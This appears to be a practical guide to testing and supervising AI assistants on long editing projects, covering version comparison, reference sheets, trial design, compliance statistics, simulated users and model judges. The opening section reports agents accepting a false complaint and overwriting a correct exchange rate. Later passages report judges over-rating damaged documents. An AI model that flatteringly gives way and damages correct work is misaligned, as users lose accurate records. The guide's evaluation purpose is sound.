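An assistant can change a correct figure in a document because the user says it is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond to false complaints about their work. In one case, a user pasted in a claim that the approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the files, 0.92 was the approved rate for the period, and only the treasury's own data feed could show a later change.

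GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the claim and told a subagent to set the rate to 0.88. The subagent changed the file and checked that the new number was in place. The task description mentioned only the edit, so the subagent had no reason to check whether the number was right. Grok 4.5 also accepted the claim, even after reading the records, but its run ended before it changed anything.

The paper classifies 35% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs as "confessed destructive correction", in which the agent accepts the blame and damages correct work. The test is full of false complaints, so 35% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in an ordinary office. But it does mean the officer should be careful with a casual "isn't that figure wrong?" It is safer to ask the assistant to check the figure against the latest accounts and report what it finds before editing anything.

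### A long project that worked

Laban and colleagues built DELEGATE-52 in a long collaboration with AI, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents suggested domains, searched for documents and drafted editing tasks. A human researcher reviewed the output at each of eight stages and decided what to change. In the team's own test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 27% of the content.

The team also tested the editing tasks repeatedly and deleted or rewrote the faulty ones. Every finished environment then had to pass 23 automatic checks, including checks that its document was the right length and that the original scored exactly 1 when compared with itself.

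This is a single project, described by the people who ran it, and much of it was programming. But it shows that an assistant can be useful over a long project even if it would damage documents when left alone for 20 edits. The difference was that errors could be caught at several points before the next stage built on them.

### Comparing versions

The officer can create similar chances by saving a copy of the report before each round of editing and comparing it with the new version. Most word processors can list every difference between two files. If the officer asked for changes to chapter 5 and the list includes a changed number in chapter 3, the problem is obvious.

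A new draft is worth comparing with the last version the officer approved, as well as with the previous draft. If it is compared only with the previous draft, an error missed once will be in both versions the next time, and later comparisons won't show it.

A comparison is less helpful when the assistant has moved everything around, because nearly every line will appear as a change, so totals and counts are better. If the assistant splits a table of grants by region, the regional tables should together have the same number of rows and add up to the same amount as the original. This check catches a missing grant or a miscopied payment, but not a grant in the wrong region.

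Asking another model whether two versions say the same thing is a poor substitute. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4, its ratings for versions of similar length correlated at only 0.47 with the specialised programs' scores. Models acting as judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly. It makes more sense to let ordinary software find the differences and then ask the assistant to explain any that look odd.

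### Keeping a reference sheet

A reference sheet is a short document with the facts and style decisions that every part of the work has to respect. Editors and novelists used such sheets long before AI. The contents depend on the project:

| Annual report | Novel |
|---|---|
| Names and job titles, spelled correctly | Characters' names, ages and appearance |
| Where to find each current figure | Dates, places and the order of events |
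| Final decisions about structure and wording | What each character knows at the end of each chapter |
| Style rules, with a short approved passage | Rules for the narrator's voice, with a short sample |

The sheet should state the rules as well as give samples, because Fable 5.1 missed Epoch's style despite having many examples. The sheet also lets the assistant work on a chapter without reading every earlier draft. Having less to read could help too, since GPT 5.4 preserved more of its documents when the researchers removed the files it didn't need.

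There is no direct evidence that reference sheets help in creative work, and a mistake in a sheet will spread throughout the work. The officer should therefore approve every change to the sheet. An assistant that rewrites it after each session could damage it just as it could damage any other document.

### Limiting what each edit can change

Edits are safest when the assistant has no access to most of the document. The officer could keep each chapter in its own file and give the assistant only the one that needs changing. An 800-word finance chapter is roughly 1,000 tokens. At that length, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content after 20 edits, compared with 59.9% at 10,000 tokens. Those documents were mostly lists and tables, so the exact numbers won't carry over to prose.

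It also helps to ask for one kind of change at a time. In single pairs of edits, GPT 5.2 scored an average of 94.0% on tasks with one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6% on tasks with five. But splitting a big request into five small ones could make things worse if the assistant rewrites the whole chapter each time. The officer should ask it to replace only the affected paragraph and then check that it did.

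Small edits can leave other parts of a document out of date. If the budget changes in chapter 2, the chart in chapter 6 has to change too. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that finds the passages relevant to an edit by using a map of how the parts of a document depend on each other. Its tests include 160 cases with three to five edits that build on one another. Without such a system, the officer can search the whole report for the old figure and have the assistant correct each place separately. If a change is identical everywhere, such as a programme's new name, find-and-replace can make it without a model and without rewriting anything else.

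## Testing an assistant before relying on it

The officer can roughly test whether an assistant will manage this year's annual report by trying it on last year's. Published scores don't measure this. The officer still has last year's accounts, drafts and finished version, so mistakes are easy to recognise.

### Planning the trial

The officer first lists everything the assistant has to retain from one turn or session to the next. For the annual report, the list includes the spelling, the order of summary and detail, the budget, the table labels and the rule to ask before changing any figure.

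Some of these are hard to score because two people may disagree about whether a paragraph counts as a summary. It helps to add a rule that a simple search can check, such as writing "per cent" and never "%". The assistant should be likely to break the rule if nobody mentions it. Otherwise, following it doesn't show that the assistant kept track of the instruction. Canaverde and colleagues kept a rule in SEQUOR only if models broke it at least 70% of the time unprompted. The officer can check whether a rule is suitable by requesting a page or two without mentioning it.

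The trial also needs a revision, a change that the officer only implies, a summary and a new session. It might go like this:

| Turn | What the officer does | What to check from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides the old reports and asks for British spelling, "per cent", and no changed figures without permission | Spelling, "%" signs, figures and table labels |
| 6 and 9 | Moves the summary to the top of a draft | Whether new chapters open with a summary |
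| 15 | Cuts the budget from £2.4 million to £2.1 million | Any "2.4" in new text |
| 22 | Asks for an appendix without a summary | The appendix and the chapter after it |
| 28 and 31 | Replaces the opening summary with a short story, without comment | Whether the next chapter opens with a story, or the assistant asks |
| 36 | Has the product summarise the conversation, then types "carry on" | Everything that still applies |
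| 42 | Starts a new session | Everything that still applies |

One chapter should contain a figure that doesn't match the accounts, because otherwise nothing would lead the assistant to break the rule about figures. If the product can't summarise on demand, the officer can have the assistant read long files until it summarises automatically.

Fifty turns is a reasonable length for a test. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a set of longer real projects with a median of 26 user turns, and about a tenth of them had more than 65. The amount of text matters too, so the assistant should open the real accounts and redraft whole chapters during the test.

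After every turn, the officer marks each rule as followed, broken or not applicable. Scoring only the finished report would not show when the assistant first broke a rule. The officer then deletes any notes that the memory feature saved, so that they don't carry over into the second run, and repeats the whole trial from a fresh copy of the folder.

### What a 98% score means

Suppose the assistant follows the spelling rule in 98% of turns. If lapses are independent, the chance of getting through 50 turns without one is

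0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

If turns are independent, an assistant that follows a rule 98% of the time has less than a 2% chance of following it for 200 turns in a row. To have a 90% chance of following it for 50 turns in a row, the assistant would need to follow it 99.8% of the time.

Lapses are probably not independent, because a mistake stays in the history and the model may copy it. If each lapse lasts five turns on average, the same 98% compliance rate leaves about 80% of runs with no lapses. In the extreme case, the assistant breaks the rule throughout 2% of runs and never in the others, so 98% of runs have no lapses.

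The average can therefore hide large differences. Here are two imaginary assistants, each with ten runs of 50 turns:

| | Lapses | Average compliance | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | One in every run | 98% | 0 of 10 |
| Assistant B | Ten in one run, none in the others | 98% | 9 of 10 |

The difference hardly matters for spelling, because a spelling checker will catch most mistakes. For the rule about figures, assistant A changes one number without permission in every report, while assistant B usually changes none but occasionally changes ten. For each rule, the officer should record the number of clean runs and the worst run, as well as the average.

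### How many runs to do

Telling a 90% rate of clean runs from a 95% rate takes far more runs than most people would guess. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of runs needed for each assistant is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first two numbers set a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.90 and 0.95, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs of each assistant.

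Counting turns instead of runs doesn't solve this problem, because turns in the same run tend to go well or badly together. Nine runs of 50 turns contain 450 turns, but if the correlation between turns in the same run is 0.1, they give only as much information as about 76 independent turns (450 / (1 + 49 × 0.1)).

Published comparisons have the same problem. Raghavendra and colleagues had 150 multi-turn runs for each model, yet the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.8's score of 26.7% still ran from 20.2% to 34.3%. GPT 5.5's score of 24.7% is well within that range.

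The officer mainly needs to find serious problems, which takes only a few runs. An assistant that fails half the time would pass five runs in a row only 3% of the time. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an assistant that fails one run in four would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

### Why a short trial can mislead

Average compliance of 98% over 50 turns could also mean perfect compliance for the first 40 turns and 90% for the last ten. A trial that stopped at turn 40 would show no failures, but only about 35% of full runs would finish without one (0.9¹⁰).

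Short trials can also produce misleading comparisons. In SEQUOR, the hardest condition in the first ten turns was not the hardest later, and in DELEGATE-52, two models that performed about equally at the start performed very differently after 20 edits.

How the user gives the task can also change how models rank. In SWE-Interact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked last of five models when it got the whole request at once, and third when the user revealed it gradually. This difference may be due to chance, because the bottom three models scored similarly in the gradual version.

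Some failures can't appear in a short trial. If the conversation never gets long enough for the product to summarise it, the officer won't learn whether a summary would keep the rule about figures.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a run goes wrong, the officer can go back to just before the mistake, change one thing and try again. Because results vary even when nothing changes, the officer should also rerun the turn several times without the change. If the error appears in eight of ten unchanged reruns and one of ten changed ones, the change very probably made the difference, but five against three would be very weak evidence.

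These changes help to separate the five faults:

| Change | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user currently wants | The answer omits the rule, and the rule isn't in the summary or notes either | The information is missing |
| Supply only the relevant passages, in a new session | The error disappears, although those passages were in the window before | The information was there but unused |
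| Give a perfect summary in a new session, with no old values | The error disappears, although restating the rule in the old conversation didn't help | The assistant was using outdated information |
| Restate the rule just before the request | The error remains, even with a perfect summary in a new session | The assistant can state the rule but doesn't act on it |
| Turn memory off or delete the note | The error disappears | The assistant applied a remembered preference where it didn't belong |

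Suppose chapter 6 gives the budget as £2.4 million after it has been revised to £2.1 million. The officer restates the new figure, but the old one still appears in six of ten reruns. The old figure never appears in a new session with a summary that mentions only £2.1 million. The old drafts in the original session are then the likely cause, so the officer should start a new session after each big revision.

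Restating a rule can fix the problem whether the rule was missing or unused, so the officer also has to check the summary, the notes or the list of loaded files to find out which. Supplying only the relevant passages doesn't always help, as the HorizonBench experiments showed.

More than one fault can be present, so a change may remove only some of the errors. It also helps to check that the officer stated the requirement in that run.

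### How far to trust simulated users

In a trial this small, the officer can play the user. Researchers who need thousands of conversations usually have a model do it, and several studies from 2026 found that using a model affects the results.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most simulated users made the agent's job easier by putting more details into each message and pushing back less. GPT-4o, as a simulated user, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When the researchers used these findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5 mini more lifelike, it resembled people less overall.

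Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent on 18 shopping tasks. With people in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the first gap may be chance, because the researchers chose the hardest tasks from only five simulated runs each, and an agent can fail five times at a task it sometimes completes. The average error in simulated results was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

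The same agent can score differently depending on which simulated user it is tested with. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks with seven simulated users, and its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. These early disclosures barely changed the score, but they left the agent with less to find out.

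Such behaviour is especially damaging in a test of whether an assistant keeps track of things. A simulated user who mentions the spelling rule again gives the assistant a reminder, while one who forgets the rule won't object when the assistant breaks it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found an example of the second problem. The real user had repeatedly asked for an image in 8K resolution. The simulated user had this requirement in its instructions but dropped it and approved a much smaller image. In another case, an agent wrote prompts for a logo and banner but made neither, and the simulated user called its work "perfect".

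They also planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and found that four existing sets of checks caught at most six. Their own set caught all ten, though they had designed it with these faults in mind. They then tried six simulators on 351 real sessions. The best simulator's ranking of nine agents had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67 with the ranking based on real users' reactions. If there were no ties, 6 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the wrong order.

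Simulated users can still separate good assistants from bad ones cheaply, which is the best argument for using them. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and nine models. When they gave simulated users detailed profiles of those people, the resulting ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as using people. But the conversations averaged only seven or eight turns, so they don't show whether simulated users stay realistic over 50 turns.

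Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, used a simulated user and a model judge to rank 25 versions of customer-service agents. The ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with a ranking by task success, and 0.93 when a different model played the user. When two agents had similar success rates, however, the method ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the rates were far apart. A simulated test is therefore useful for ruling out weak assistants, but not for choosing between good ones with similar success rates.

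Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend confirming the main results with people on a smaller set of tasks. Even one run with a colleague playing the user could show the officer whether the prepared messages are unusually clear.

### How often model judges are wrong

Scoring five runs of 50 turns against six rules takes up to 1,500 decisions, so the officer may want a model to do some of it. The best models are roughly as accurate as a person. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check single requirements and averaged their accuracy on those that were met and those that weren't. The best model score was 94.7% on research reports of about 7,000 tokens, compared with 94.5% for human annotators, and 89.4% on coding runs of about 49,000 tokens, compared with 90.5%. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.6-Terra agreed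 with people on 90.5% of 4,390 decisions about long computer tasks.

A judge's errors matter a lot when testing whether an assistant can get through a long conversation without breaking a rule. The judge that Canaverde and colleagues used wrongly failed 11.5% of answers that followed a rule and passed only 0.7% of those that broke it. If these errors were independent, an assistant that never broke a rule would get a perfect score over 50 turns in only about 0.2% of runs. But a constant error rate wouldn't explain why scores fell over the conversation.

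A tester can correct an average for these errors. If the true compliance rate is t, the judge will pass about 0.883t + 0.007(1 − t) of the answers, allowing for a few unreadable verdicts. An observed rate of 80% then means a true rate of about 90.5%. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rate can depend on the runs it reads, so a correction that works for one assistant may be wrong for another. The paper recommends checking a random sample by hand.

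Overall accuracy can also hide a judge's failure to notice violations. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 requirements, 555 of which were fully met. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time and never catch a mistake. Adding more judges may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different models often make the same errors.

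Judges are most accurate about things they can observe directly. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge made no errors about whether a phone agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions such as whether it had summarised something correctly. The officer can check spelling and "%" signs with ordinary software, and use the model judge only for chapter openings.

The judge also needs to see the right text and have somewhere to record each problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined a company's food-ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*. In one batch of conversations, the agent's automatic checks caught only two of nine recurring problems. The checks mostly missed problems that developed over several turns, such as losing track of what was in the basket. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a possible bug in 125. None of these notes led to a failed check,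 because the scoring form had no category for most such problems and the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the judge's scores. The officer's form should therefore have a row for every item on the original list, and the judge should get the earlier instructions along with each new chapter.

A pleasant conversation is weak evidence that the assistant did the work correctly. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 conversations. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed the task, almost the same as the overall failure rate. The officer should score the files rather than the assistant's description of them, then personally check every violation the judge reports and a random sample of the turns it passes.
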